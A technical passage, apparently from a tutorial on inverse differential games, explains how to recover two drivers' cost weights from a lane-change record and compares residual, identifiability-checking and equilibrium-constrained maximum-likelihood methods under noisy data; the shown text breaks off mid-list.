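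With an exact record of the lane change, we can find driver 1's weight θ₁ without solving the Riccati equation. The conditions a = ψ₁ and dψ₁/dt = −θ₁x give θ₁ = −(da/dt)/x, which is the rate at which the driver reduces a, divided by the current shortfall x.

In 2017, Rothfuß and colleagues proposed a residual method for several players. The same year, *Inverse noncooperative differential games* also proposed a nested approach, in which an outer search adjusts the weights and an inner step computes the behaviour they imply. Molloy and colleagues took the quadratic program above from earlier work on single-agent control, extended it to several players, and derived explicit solutions.

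Molloy and colleagues added a second method, which makes the costate satisfy its equation exactly and penalises only violations of the action condition, at times the analyst chooses. The analyst can therefore leave out moments when a player's control is at its limit, such as full braking, because the simple action condition need not hold then. Eliminating the costates in the lane change is the discrete counterpart of this method. Awasthi and Lamperski (2020) extended the residual method to games with constraints on both states and actions.

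Molloy and colleagues tested both of their methods on a simulated game based on how birds avoid mid-air collisions. The game had twelve state variables and seven features per player. Given exact trajectories, the first method recovered the weights to within 0.05% and the second to within 0.17%. They attributed the remaining error to the numerical solver.

### What one misreading does

Suppose the analyst misreads the final shortfall as 1.9 metres instead of 1. (Per metre of initial shortfall, that is 0.10 instead of 0.053.) Everything else in the record is exact. Driver 1's equations are now

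5 = 5.9θ₁ and 1 = 1.9θ₁.

The first gives a weight of 0.85 and the second gives 0.53. Least squares returns

θ̂₁ = (5 · 5.9 + 1 · 1.9) / (5.9² + 1.9²) = 31.4/38.42 ≈ 0.82,

which is closer to the first because the first equation has the larger coefficient. For driver 2 the estimate is 1.63. One bad reading of a shared state has lowered both weights by 18%. If the analyst keeps the costates as unknowns and penalises violations of their recursion too, the estimates are slightly better, at 0.85 and 1.70.

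Solving the forward game with weights of 0.82 and 1.63 gives a final shortfall of about 1.32 metres, which matches neither the true value nor the recorded one. The residual method never computes this equilibrium, so it doesn't reveal the mismatch. It also doesn't use the fact that 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, which would expose this particular misreading. The dynamics contain no weights or costates, so they don't affect the least-squares solution.

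More data would not necessarily help. Suppose a second record of the same manoeuvre has the opposite error, with a final shortfall of 0.1 metres. The two errors average to zero, but the estimates from pooling the records do not return to the true weights:

| Final shortfall in the record | Estimate of θ₁ | Estimate of θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m (exact) | 1 | 2 |
| 1.9 m | 0.82 | 1.63 |
| 0.1 m | 1.22 | 2.45 |
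| 1.9 m and 0.1 m, pooled | 0.94 | 1.88 |

Ordinary least squares assumes that the errors are in the quantity being explained, here the driver's moves, but the misreading is in the *regressors*, the quantities that multiply the unknown weight. Over many records, errors in s₀ and s₁ cancel in the numerator of the formula for θ̂₁. The denominator contains squares, and squared errors are positive, so they add up instead of cancelling. This makes the denominator too large on average and the estimated weight too small. Even with unlimited records, errors of this size would give an estimate of 0.94. If the analyst had instead misread driver 1's second move as 1.9 metres in one record and 0.1 in another, the pooled estimate would be exactly 1.

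Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger, 2023) identified it in the single-agent version of the method. There, the analyst computes the states from the recorded actions, so errors in the actions also enter the regressors. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) had already proved that the KKT-based estimator of Keshavarz and colleagues can converge to wrong values as the amount of data grows. Because the residual method treats a game as a set of single-agent problems, it has the same weakness in games.

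*Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017) attributes the fault to the residual these estimators minimise, which measures how far the recorded data are from optimal. Noise makes even optimal behaviour look suboptimal, so the true parameters need not have the smallest residual.

The bias also depends on the constraint that rules out the all-zero solution. If the analyst fixes the weight on the gap at 1 and estimates the weight on effort, the shortfalls become the dependent variable, and pooling the two bad records gives the correct ratio of weights. Molloy and colleagues call the choice of constraint arbitrary, which is true for the exact trajectories they study. With noisy data, it would be sensible to fix the weight on whichever feature the analyst measured worst. This is only a partial remedy, because most games have several features and the others remain regressors.

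### Where the method works well

When the record is accurate, few methods do better than the residual method. It uses only first-order conditions, so a record of a local equilibrium is enough. The least-squares problem is convex, so any local minimum is also global. The players' problems can be solved in parallel. Nested methods solve a game or control problem again for each trial set of weights, whereas the method of Molloy and colleagues solves one differential equation per player and then does some matrix algebra. *Online Inverse Identification of Noncooperative Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and Yu, 2021) gives a discrete-time version that processes states and actions recursively.

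The complexity results of Aswani and colleagues suggest that the speed depends on noiseless data. For a single decision-maker with a convex problem, the inverse problem can be solved in polynomial time when the data are noiseless. Their formulation for noisy data converges to the right parameters under suitable conditions, but it is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known for the general case.

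The data requirements are severe because the analyst needs every state, and every action of the player in question, for the whole game. Cameras record positions, so the analyst has to compute actions such as acceleration from differences between successive positions. At ten frames a second, a one-centimetre error in a single position changes the computed acceleration at that moment by 2 metres per second squared, which is large for ordinary driving.

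Peters and colleagues measured how noise affects the residual method in a simulated two-player game in which vehicles had to avoid a collision. They first estimated a trajectory that obeyed the dynamics and fitted the noisy observations, then applied the residual method to it. Without noise, this recovered the true weights reliably, even when the observations left out the vehicles' speeds, but its accuracy fell quickly as the noise increased. Across 880 noisy records, 104 of the estimates produced games too badly conditioned for the researchers to solve. The number rose to 218 when the observations left out speed. Some of these failures can arise when the estimated weight on keeping a distance overwhelms the weight on effort.

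The features also have to be right. Suppose the analyst again assumes that the drivers care only about the final shortfall. Driver 1's equations are then 5 = θ₁ and 1 = θ₁, and least squares gives 3, the average of 5 and 1. The estimate for driver 2 is 6. In the game with these weights, driver 1 opens 3 metres twice and driver 2 opens 6 metres twice. The final shortfall is 1 metre, as in the record, but the shortfall after the first interval is 10 metres instead of 4. Here the analyst can detect a problem from the residuals of 2 metres in each of driver 1's equations. A large residual does not show whether the features, the measurements or the assumption of equilibrium is at fault, and Karg and colleagues conclude that the residual cannot be used to validate a game model of human behaviour.

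### Recent convex formulations

A low residual does not guarantee that the estimated game is well behaved. As the case of θ₁ = −1 showed, weights can satisfy the first-order equations in a game that has no equilibrium at all. Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026), in *Learning Parametric Monotone Games*, prevent this by restricting the search to *monotone* games. Let F(x) stack the slopes of all players' costs with respect to their own decisions x. A game is monotone with constant μ ≥ 0 if

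(x − y)ᵀ(F(x) − F(y)) ≥ μ‖x − y‖² for all x and y.

When μ is positive and there are no constraints, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and standard algorithms can find it. The lane change with weights of 1 and 2 meets this condition.

For quadratic costs, F(x) = Ax + q, where the vector q can depend on known circumstances. Bemporad and Tatarenko choose A and q to minimise the squared violations of the zero-slope condition, while requiring ½(A + Aᵀ) − μI to have no negative eigenvalues. They rule out the all-zero solution by fixing the sum of A's diagonal entries. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem, so solvers can find a global optimum.

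Each data point is a best response, meaning one player's optimal reaction to given decisions by the others, so the data need not come from an equilibrium. An open-loop dynamic game fits this framework if each player's whole sequence of actions counts as a single decision. However, the program estimates the full matrix A instead of a few weights, so one recorded lane change would be far too little data.

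Requiring monotonicity links the players' estimates, because A + Aᵀ combines the slopes of different players' costs. Bemporad and Tatarenko partly separate the estimates again with a two-stage version that first fits each player's best responses by ordinary least squares, then finds a monotone game close to those fits. The size of the second-stage problem does not depend on the number of observations. If the true game is not monotone, the method returns a monotone approximation, which may predict well but need not contain the players' actual costs.

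*Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) replaces the residual with a loss based on how far players' observed choices fall short of their best responses. The loss is designed for convex games in which the observed behaviour is only approximately an equilibrium. That suits players whose mistakes are recorded accurately. When good decisions are recorded inaccurately, the objection in *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* would seem to apply here too, because measurement noise makes those decisions look suboptimal.

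## Checking what the data can determine

A least-squares routine returns weights even when the record doesn't determine them, and it may do so without warning. With a long list of features, infinitely many sets of weights can fit the record equally well. An analyst can usually detect this problem in advance, because the main check needs only the matrix that the residual method already builds.

### Each player has its own scale

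Observed behaviour cannot determine the overall scale of a player's weights, and each player's weights can be rescaled independently. If driver 2's cost were 10J₂ instead of J₂ while driver 1's stayed at J₁, every equilibrium equation would still hold. Behaviour can therefore determine at most the ratios between each player's own weights.

In the lane change, weights of 1 and 2 mean that driver 2 will put in twice as much effort as driver 1 to remove the same shortfall. A tight gap doesn't necessarily bother driver 2 twice as much, because driver 2 may find it easier to change speed. This limits how far an analyst can use recovered costs to compare people.

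The scale also has to be positive, because multiplying a cost by −1 preserves the first-order equations but turns the player's minimum into a maximum. Fixing the weight on effort at 1 determines both the size and the sign of the scale, but it assumes that the player cares about effort. If the true weight on effort is zero, no finite values of the other weights can give the right ratios.

### The rank test

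To see whether the ratios are unique, write driver 1's equations without fixing any weight. Let w be the weight on effort. After eliminating the costates, the exact record gives

5w − 5θ₁ = 0 and w − θ₁ = 0.

The rows of coefficients are (5, −5) and (1, −1). The first is 5 times the second, so the matrix has only one independent row, which means its *rank* is 1. The solutions are the multiples of (1, 1), so fixing the scale leaves a single answer.

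In general, let player i have kᵢ weights, and let M̃ᵢ be the matrix of coefficients after the costates are gone. There are three possible results:

- If the rank is kᵢ − 1, the weights are unique up to scale.
- If the rank is lower, a whole family of weights fits the record.
- If the rank is kᵢ, only the all-zero solution fits, so no weights on these features explain the record exactly.

The rank can't exceed the number of equations, which is the player's number of actions times the number of intervals. Two intervals with one action each can therefore fix at most two ratios. Suppose the analyst allows driver 1 to weigh the two intervals differently:

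J₁ = ½ [p x₁² + q x₂² + v a₀² + w a₁²].

There are now four weights and still two equations:

5v = 4p + q and w = q.

With v fixed at 1, any q from 0 to 5 reproduces the observed moves if w = q and p = (5 − q)/4. The original driver 1, whose four weights all equal 1, would therefore make the same moves as a driver with p = 0.5 and q = w = 3, who cares more about the second interval. But the two would behave differently with another partner. If driver 2 were indifferent to the gap, the original driver 1 would open 11.4 metres in the first interval and the alternative driver 1 would open 12.7.

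Karg and colleagues give the test for the continuous-time residual method. It uses the matrix P̄ from the quadratic program over the unfixed weights and the initial costate. If P̄ has full rank, the weights are unique up to scale. With a lower rank, they are also unique up to scale if the directions P̄ leaves unconstrained change only the initial costate. The analyst can check this by computing the singular value decomposition of P̄ and confirming that the weight entries are zero in every unconstrained direction. The guarantee assumes that the record is an exact equilibrium for some weights on the chosen features.

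Noise complicates the test because it almost always makes the rows independent. When the analyst misread the final shortfall as 1.9 metres, driver 1's rows became (5, −5.9) and (1, −1.9), and only the all-zero solution satisfies both equations. The analyst can instead examine the singular values, which measure how strongly the data constrain each direction. For this record they are about 8.0 and 0.45, so one direction still fits far better than any other. If two singular values were close to zero, the estimate would be an arbitrary choice from a family of solutions that fit almost equally well. No universal threshold separates the two cases, because singular values depend on the units and on the size of the measurement errors.

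### Features that leave no trace

A column of zeros in M̃ᵢ means that the record contains no information about the corresponding weight. Suppose a driver stays exactly in the middle of the lane. The squared distance from the middle has zero slope there, so the equations hold for any weight on it. The driver may care a great deal about staying centred, or may have had no reason to steer away. Likewise, the weight on a penalty for speeding can't be determined from a record where nobody goes near the limit. A different record could provide the missing information, for example one in which a gust of wind pushes the car off centre.

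No record can weigh a feature that is constant on every feasible path. The squared initial shortfall is an obvious case, since nobody can change it. Others are harder to spot. Suppose the analyst includes the final squared shortfall, x₂², and also the growth in squared shortfall over each interval. The growth terms add up to

(x₁² − x₀²) + (x₂² − x₁²) = x₂² − 361.

This differs from x₂² only by a constant, so the analyst could move any amount of weight from one feature to the other without changing what the driver does. The two features have identical columns in the matrix, and the analyst has to drop one. In an open-loop game, a driver's weight on the other driver's effort also has a column of zeros, because that cost drops out of the driver's conditions.

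### Records of the states alone

The tests above assume that the analyst has recorded each player's actions. If the record contains only the shortfall, the open-loop equations fix just the sum of the weights, and every split of that sum fits equally well:

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Shortfall (m) | Driver 1 opens (m) | Driver 2 opens (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 19, 4, 1 | 5, then 1 | 10, then 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 19, 4, 1 | 7.5, then 1.5 | 7.5, then 1.5 |
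| 2.5 | 0.5 | 19, 4, 1 | 12.5, then 2.5 | 2.5, then 0.5 |

Starting from other shortfalls doesn't help, because everything scales in proportion to the shortfall. But one accurate measurement of one driver's move would determine both θ₁ and θ₂. If driver 1 opened 5 metres in the first interval, then θ₁ is 5/5 = 1 and θ₂ is 3 − 1 = 2.

The ambiguity arises because both drivers act on the same quantity. If a camera records each car's position, the analyst can usually work out who accelerated. The example is more like two people pushing the same trolley, because the trolley's path depends only on their combined push.

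Feedback play reveals a little more. Each driver's reaction term involves the other's weight, and the shortfall after the first interval becomes x₀ divided by

1 + S + S/(1 + S) − 2θ₁θ₂/(1 + S)², with S = θ₁ + θ₂.

The shortfalls now determine both the sum and the product of the weights, and therefore the two weights, but not which driver has which. Finding even the two values requires precise measurements, because the shortfall at the end of the first interval is 4.22 metres with weights of 1 and 2, and 4.25 metres with weights of 1.5 and 1.5.

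Li and colleagues prove that such a swap can occur even after the analyst has fixed the scale of every player's cost. Their example has three stages and the dynamics xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + u₁ + u₂. At each of the first two stages, player 1's cost is ½(Q₁x² + u₁²) and player 2's is ½(Q₂x² + 2u₂²). At the third stage, each player's cost includes only the state term. The state weights (Q₁, Q₂) = (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) give the same state path from every starting point.

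The last decision comes first in the calculation. The players' conditions are u₁ = −Q₁x₃ and 2u₂ = −Q₂x₃, so

x₃ = x₂ / (1 + Q₁ + Q₂/2).

The denominator is 2.5 for both pairs of weights, so x₃ is 0.4x₂. With weights (1, 1), player 1 removes 2/5 of the state and player 2 removes 1/5. With (0.5, 2), these fractions, known as *gains*, are swapped.

At the earlier decision, each player also takes later costs into account. Let ½Zᵢx₂² be player i's total cost from the second stage on, and let gᵢ be its gain at the last decision. Then

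Z₁ = Q₁ + g₁² + 0.4²Q₁ and Z₂ = Q₂ + 2g₂² + 0.4²Q₂,

and x₂ = x₁ / (1 + Z₁ + Z₂/2). That denominator is 2.94 for both pairs.

| State weights | Gains at the last decision | Z₁ and Z₂ | Gains at the first decision | Path from x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 and 0.2 | 1.32 and 1.24 | 0.449 and 0.211 | 1, 0.340, 0.136 |
| (0.5, 2) | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.62 and 2.64 | 0.211 and 0.449 | 1, 0.340, 0.136 |

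(The formulas for Z₁ and Z₂ printed in the paper's appendix omit a factor of 4 in one term, but the conclusion is correct.)

Halving player 2's whole cost shows that the players exchange preferences between the two solutions. Both players then have an action weight of 1, and their state weights are 1 and 0.5 in one solution and 0.5 and 1 in the other. No weights in between fit the data, so a search that improves an initial guess step by step may settle on either solution, depending on that guess.

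An analyst who picked the wrong solution would still predict every joint path correctly, but the error would appear if player 2 left. From a starting state of 1, player 1 alone would bring the state down to 0.2 with a state weight of 1, but only to 0.36 with a weight of 0.5.

### When the policies are known

Suppose the analyst knows every player's complete policy. In a linear-quadratic game with no final time, these policies have the form uᵢ = −Kᵢx, and player i's remaining cost from state x is xᵀPᵢx for some matrix Pᵢ. Let Qᵢ hold player i's weights on the state and Rᵢⱼ its weights on player j's actions. In continuous time, the feedback equilibrium conditions are

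PᵢĀ + ĀᵀPᵢ + Qᵢ + Σⱼ KⱼᵀRᵢⱼKⱼ = 0,

RᵢᵢKᵢ = BᵢᵀPᵢ,

where Ā describes how the state moves under everyone's policies and Bᵢ how player i's actions affect it.

These equations are hard to solve in the forward game, where the policies are unknown and link all the players, but they are linear in Qᵢ, Rᵢⱼ and Pᵢ when the policies are known. The first line gives Pᵢ in terms of the costs, and substituting it into the second leaves linear equations in player i's costs alone. Rᵢᵢ must also be positive definite, so that any control effort by player i adds to its cost. Many analysts also require Qᵢ to be positive semidefinite, so that a deviation of the state from zero never lowers the cost.

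*Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (Kumar and Reddy, 2026) builds on a 2019 result by Inga and colleagues to describe the set of all costs that meet these conditions. The set is convex, so any average of two solutions is also a solution. It is also a product across players, so any acceptable cost for player 1 can be paired with any acceptable cost for player 2. *Offline and Online Nonlinear Inverse Differential Games* (2024) finds that players' solutions can be combined in the same way in nonlinear games.

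A lane change with no final time shows how different the costs in such a set can be. Let dx/dt = −a − b, and suppose each driver opens the gap at a rate equal to the current shortfall, so a = x and b = x. Driver 1's cost is the integral of θx² + a² + rb², where r measures how much driver 1 wants to spare driver 2 the effort. The equilibrium conditions for driver 1 reduce to

θ + r = 3.

A driver with θ = 3 and r = 0 behaves identically to one with θ = 2 and r = 1, although only the second cares about driver 2. This happens because b always equals x, so penalising b is the same as penalising x. In the two-interval game, driver 1's last move depends on θ alone, so the analyst can separate the two motives. *The Inverse Problem of Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* shows more generally that penalties on the shared state can produce the same equilibrium as penalties on other players' actions.

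The set is often large. With n state variables and mᵢ actions, player i has n × mᵢ equations. In a game between two cars with four state variables each and two actions per driver, n is 8, so each driver has 16 equations. Qᵢ has 36 distinct entries and Rᵢᵢ has 3, so at least 22 directions remain free after the scale is fixed, even if the driver doesn't care about the other's actions. If the analyst allows only separate penalties on each state variable and each action, there are 10 weights, and 16 equations are usually enough to make them unique. The weights are then unique because the list of features is short, which isn't evidence that the list is right.

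Physical constraints can further enlarge the set of costs that fit the data. Kumar and Reddy study systems in which some quantities adjust instantly to satisfy a law such as conservation of power in an electrical network. These quantities add more cost weights than equations. An analyst who left out such a constraint might also attribute its effects to the players' preferences. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, note that the answer may not be unique even when two players have exactly opposed interests and make partly random choices. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* leaves identifiability in games with inequality constraints to future work.

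### How many demonstrations it takes

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the policies from recorded states and actions. With exact records, ordinary least squares recovers a linear policy as long as the states vary in every direction. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Günther, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition *persistence of excitation* and requires the average of xxᵀ over the record to be safely invertible. If two cars always keep the same distance apart, for example, the analyst can't tell from the record how either driver would react to a change in that distance. Even when the condition holds, the data determine only the policies, and Günther and colleagues still find many costs consistent with them.

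Ren and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Identifying Time-varying Costs in Finite-horizon Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, calculate how errors in the policies carry over to the costs. They consider games with T steps, random disturbances and weights that can change at every step. A number of demonstrations proportional to ε⁻² log(1/δ) is enough to keep the error in a player's policy at any one step below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The error in the weights at step t is then at most proportional to ε, with probability at least

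(1 − δ)^(T − t + 1).

Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations. The guarantee weakens towards the start of the game because the method works backwards and errors accumulate. With 20 steps and δ = 0.01, it holds with about 99% probability at the last step and about 82% at the first.

The bound assumes that the analyst observes the states exactly and that only the actions are noisy. It also assumes that noise changes neither the rank of the equations nor which weights are at their lower limit. More importantly, it limits the distance between the estimated weights and those the same method would return if given the exact policies, which may differ from the players' real weights. For example, in a game with three state variables and one action per player, each step has 4 equations for 13 unknowns.

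Ren and Kamgarpour also simulated three cars crossing a junction. Costs estimated from 100 demonstrations reproduced the cars' states with an average error of 0.10, close to the 0.07 they obtained from the exact policies. With 20 demonstrations, the error was 0.47. The experiment tested how well the estimated costs reproduce behaviour but did not compare them with the true costs.

### Collecting more informative data

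Varying the starting state helps only if it produces new equations. In the lane change, a starting shortfall of 38 metres doubles every number in the record, so the equations stay the same. In games with several state variables, starting states that aren't multiples of each other can raise the rank.

Changing the partner can work where changing the start does not. Take the version of driver 1 with four weights, and suppose the analyst also records this driver with an indifferent driver 2 (first move 11.4 metres, shortfalls 7.6 and 3.8). With v = 1, the two records give

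5 = 4p + q and 11.4 = 7.6p + 3.8q,

whose only solution is p = q = 1. The other equation, w = q, then gives w = 1. This remedy assumes that driver 1 has the same preferences with both partners, and outside a laboratory the analyst may have to wait for a suitable partner to come along.

Recording actions removes the ambiguity in both the open-loop lane change and the example of Li and colleagues. This requires either putting sensors on each player or computing accelerations from positions, and that computation magnifies small measurement errors.

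### Choosing among costs that fit equally well

When better data aren't available, the analyst can add a rule that picks one solution. Li and colleagues suggest *regularisation*, which here means adding a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In their example this sum is 2 for (1, 1) and 4.25 for (0.5, 2), so the penalty selects (1, 1), which they had taken as the truth. It would select the same pair if the truth were (0.5, 2), and it does so only because of the arbitrary scale of player 2's cost. If the analyst first halves that cost, the solutions become (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which have equal penalties.

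Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory*, instead choose the *incenter*. The weights consistent with the data form a cone, and the incenter is the direction inside it with the largest angle to the nearest part of the boundary. Errors in the data move the boundary, so small errors are least likely to rule out this choice. If the players did not play an exact equilibrium, there may be no consistent weights, and the method then looks for weights that violate the conditions as little as possible.

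Cui and colleagues tested the method on games in which each player makes a single decision. In a simulated price competition between two firms, the average error in the normalised parameters was 0.66 for their best version and 0.98 for the best competing method. In a quantity competition between three firms, the errors were 0.56 and 1.09. Their best version used prior knowledge that the games were monotone, but the version without it also beat the other methods. The errors are still large. If the vectors were normalised to length 1, an error of 0.66 puts the estimate about 39 degrees from the true vector.

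The exact definition requires a cone with an interior. In a smooth game without limits on the actions, the equilibrium conditions are equations, so the consistent weights form a slice with no interior. The analyst can still apply the rule within the slice and treat zero weights as its boundary. For driver 1 with four weights, the edges of the slice are at q = 0 and q = 5. With v = 1, the direction halfway between them gives p = 1.02 and q = w = 0.92, which is close to the original driver's weights. But a driver with p = 0.5 and q = w = 3 would produce the same record and so get the same estimate. The estimate also depends on the units. With the shortfall in decimetres and effort in metres, the rule gives w = 0.82 instead of 0.92.

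An analyst who doesn't need a single answer can report the whole range of weights consistent with the record. In this example, with v = 1 and non-negative weights, p lies between 0 and 1.25, while q and w lie between 0 and 5. The record therefore puts an upper limit on how much driver 1 minds the early gap, but driver 1 may not mind it at all.

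## Estimating costs from noisy and incomplete observations

The residual method's estimates were wrong for both drivers because they were based on a misread shortfall. When the record may contain errors, an analyst can estimate the true trajectory along with the costs. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues developed this approach for games in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021), and Peters and colleagues extended it in 2023. Their *equilibrium-constrained method* searches for costs and a trajectory that together satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, with the trajectory as close as possible to the observations.

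### One joint problem

The method solves

maximise p(y | x, u) over θ, x, u and λ, subject to G(x, u, λ; θ) = 0.

Here p(y | x, u) is the measurement model, and G stacks the KKT conditions. The value of p(y | x, u) at the recorded y is called the *likelihood*. The weights, states, actions and costates are all unknowns. The residual method was biased because it multiplied weights by noisy readings. This formulation avoids that because the observations appear only in the likelihood.

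The usual noise model adds a random Gaussian error to each observation:

yₜ = hₜ(xₜ, uₜ) + nₜ.

The function hₜ gives the reading that a perfect sensor would return. If a camera records positions but not speeds, for example, hₜ simply leaves the speeds out. Let Cₜ be the covariance matrix of the error nₜ. Taking the negative logarithm of the likelihood then turns the problem into constrained least squares:

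minimise Σₜ (yₜ − hₜ(xₜ, uₜ))ᵀ Cₜ⁻¹ (yₜ − hₜ(xₜ, uₜ)), subject to G(x, u, λ; θ) = 0.

The inverse covariance gives more influence to more precise readings. If there are several records, each has its own trajectory and costates, but all share the same weights. With an exact and complete record, the problem reduces to the linear equations of the residual method.

The maximum-likelihood approach comes from work on single agents. *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers* (Menner and Zeilinger, 2020) compares a residual method with two maximum-likelihood methods that enforce the KKT conditions. The residual method did worse, even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In games, the maximum-likelihood formulation remains standard. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) uses it with observations that may be noisy, partial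 or missing at some steps.

### The misread shortfall again

When the weights are unknown, the lane change has twelve unknowns but still only ten equations, so choosing the two weights determines everything else. As before, x₂ = 19/(1 + 3S + S²) and x₁ = (1 + S)x₂, where S = θ₁ + θ₂. Driver 1 opens θ₁(x₁ + x₂) and then θ₁x₂.

Suppose again that the analyst misreads the final shortfall as 1.9 metres instead of 1. If all six readings count equally, the method minimises

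(x₁ − 4)² + (x₂ − 1.9)² + (a₀ − 5)² + (a₁ − 1)² + (b₀ − 10)² + (b₁ − 2)².

The minimum is at weights of about 0.90 and 1.82, which are closer to the true weights of 1 and 2 than the residual method's 0.82 and 1.63. Treating the starting shortfall as another uncertain reading would barely change the result.

The improvement may come from the dynamics alone, since 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 already contradicts the misreading. To test this, the analyst can first *smooth* the record by finding the closest trajectory that obeys the dynamics, without considering the players' costs, and then apply the residual method to the smoothed trajectory.

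| Trajectory | x₁ | x₂ | Driver 1 opens | Driver 2 opens | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record, used directly by the residual method | 4 | 1.9 | 5, then 1 | 10, then 2 | 0.82 and 1.63 |
| Smoothed record, then residual method | 4.16 | 1.65 | 4.92, then 0.75 | 9.92, then 1.75 | 0.82 and 1.66 |
| Equilibrium-constrained fit | 4.26 | 1.15 | 4.87, then 1.03 | 9.86, then 2.09 | 0.90 and 1.82 |
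| Truth | 4 | 1 | 5, then 1 | 10, then 2 | 1 and 2 |

Smoothing barely helps. The dynamics reveal an error in the second interval but not which reading is wrong, so the smoother spreads the error over all the readings. It lowers the final shortfall by only 0.25 metres and wrongly reduces each driver's second move by the same amount.

The equilibrium equations add the missing information. In an equilibrium, a final shortfall of 1.9 metres would require an S of about 1.85. The shortfall after the first interval would then be 5.4 metres instead of 4, and the two first moves would total 13.6 metres instead of 15. Fitting the bad reading would therefore worsen the fit to several good ones. The method instead puts the final shortfall at 1.15 metres, which removes 0.75 metres of the 0.9-metre error.

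Knowing which instrument is unreliable improves the estimates further. If readings of the final shortfall typically have three times the error of the others, the squared error in that reading should count one-ninth as much. With this weighting, the estimates are about 0.99 and 1.98. For repeated single-agent records with unknown noise levels, Rickenbach and colleagues suggest fitting the trajectory and weights, recomputing the noise covariance from the remaining errors, and then repeating both steps.

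### More records now help

Pooling two records with opposite errors did not remove the residual method's bias. The equilibrium-constrained method does better:

| Final shortfall in the record | Residual method | Equilibrium-constrained method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 m | 0.82 and 1.63 | 0.90 and 1.82 |
| 0.1 m | 1.22 and 2.45 | 1.10 and 2.18 |
| 1.9 m and 0.1 m, pooled | 0.94 and 1.88 | 1 and 2 |

Both records start from 19 metres and share the same weights, so they must have the same equilibrium. Fitting one trajectory to two records by least squares gives the same result as fitting it to their average. Here the errors cancel in the average, which leaves the exact record.

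Rickenbach and colleagues prove a general version for a single agent with linear dynamics and quadratic features. If the errors average to zero and the solver finds the global optimum, the estimates converge to the true weights as the number of records grows. The proof assumes that every record is a noisy copy of the same optimal sequence, a condition that is easier to meet in laboratory experiments than in road traffic.

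They also compared a residual method with joint estimation in simulations. For two of the three systems, their joint method penalised violations of the KKT conditions instead of forbidding them. In a model of a steered vehicle with true weights between 3 and 10, the residual method's root-mean-square error in the weights was about 3.2 at all three noise levels. The joint method's error was 0.29 at the lowest level and 0.98 at the highest. The joint method's advantage was smaller in a model of blood glucose control, where its error at the highest noise level was 0.12, compared with 0.24 for the residual method.

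### Filling in what nobody recorded

Because the equilibrium conditions link all the players, one player's behaviour can reveal another's costs. Suppose the analyst knows the starting shortfall and records only driver 1's moves, 5 metres and then 1. Nobody measures the later shortfalls or driver 2's moves. The residual method can't even write down its equations, because it needs x₁ and x₂. But dividing driver 1's first move by the second gives

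a₀/a₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/x₂ = 2 + S.

The ratio is 5, so S is 3. The final shortfall is then 19/19 = 1 metre, driver 1's weight is 1/1 = 1, and driver 2's weight is 3 − 1 = 2. Driver 1 eased off sharply after the first interval, which would have been worthwhile only if driver 2 was helping.

This inference relies heavily on the model. With two readings and two unknown weights, no data are left over to check for mistakes. If the analyst reads driver 1's second move as 1.1 metres instead of 1, the estimates fall to 0.88 and 1.67. The calculation also assumes driver 1 correctly anticipated what driver 2 would do.

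The method can't supply information that the equilibrium conditions don't contain. If the record has only the shortfalls, every pair of weights that adds up to 3 fits perfectly, so the solver's answer depends on where it started. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) makes the same criticism of maximum likelihood in general, which may return an inaccurate parameter value when several explain the observations equally well. This method therefore needs the uniqueness checks as much as the residual method did.

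### Why the problem is nonconvex

Estimating the trajectory makes the problem harder to solve, because driver 1's condition for the second move, a₁ = θ₁x₂, now multiplies two unknowns. A driver with a weight of 0.5 who faces a final shortfall of 4 metres opens 2 metres, and so does a driver with a weight of 2 who faces 1 metre. The point halfway between these two solutions has a weight of 1.25, a shortfall of 2.5 metres and the same move of 2 metres. It violates the condition, because 1.25 × 2.5 is about 3.1. In a convex problem, every point between two permitted points is also permitted, so this problem is not convex.

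The joint problem is nonconvex even when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the sensors measure the states directly. Nonlinear dynamics add further products of unknowns, because the costates multiply derivatives that depend on the unknown states.

Nonconvexity can produce several separate answers. Suppose the analyst records only the final shortfall, 1 metre. The equilibrium equations then require

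1 + 3S + S² = 19,

which holds for S = 3 and also for S = −6. Weights of −2 and −4, for example, satisfy every equation. The drivers first open 8 and 16 metres, overshooting the desired gap by 5 metres, and then close it by 2 and 4. As with the earlier weight of −1, the costs have no minimum, so this is not an equilibrium. Requiring the weights to be positive rules it out, but in larger games several local solutions may remain even with positive weights.

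Rickenbach and colleagues point out that the linear-quadratic version for one agent is convex in the trajectory when the weights are fixed, and convex in the weights when the trajectory is fixed. Some algorithms use this structure to guarantee a global optimum. But alternating between the two would make no progress in the lane change, because fixing the weights leaves only one equilibrium, and fixing that equilibrium gives back the same weights.

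### Solving it in practice

A practical procedure has five steps:

1. Smooth the observations, using the dynamics but not the equilibrium conditions. Peters and colleagues use the result as the starting guess for the states and actions.
2. Choose starting weights and costates. Rickenbach and colleagues suggest averaging the records and applying the residual method to the average. For the single misread record in the lane change, the residual method applied to the smoothed trajectory gives starting weights of 0.82 and 1.66.
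3. Fix the scale of the weights and keep them positive, which rules out the all-zero solution.
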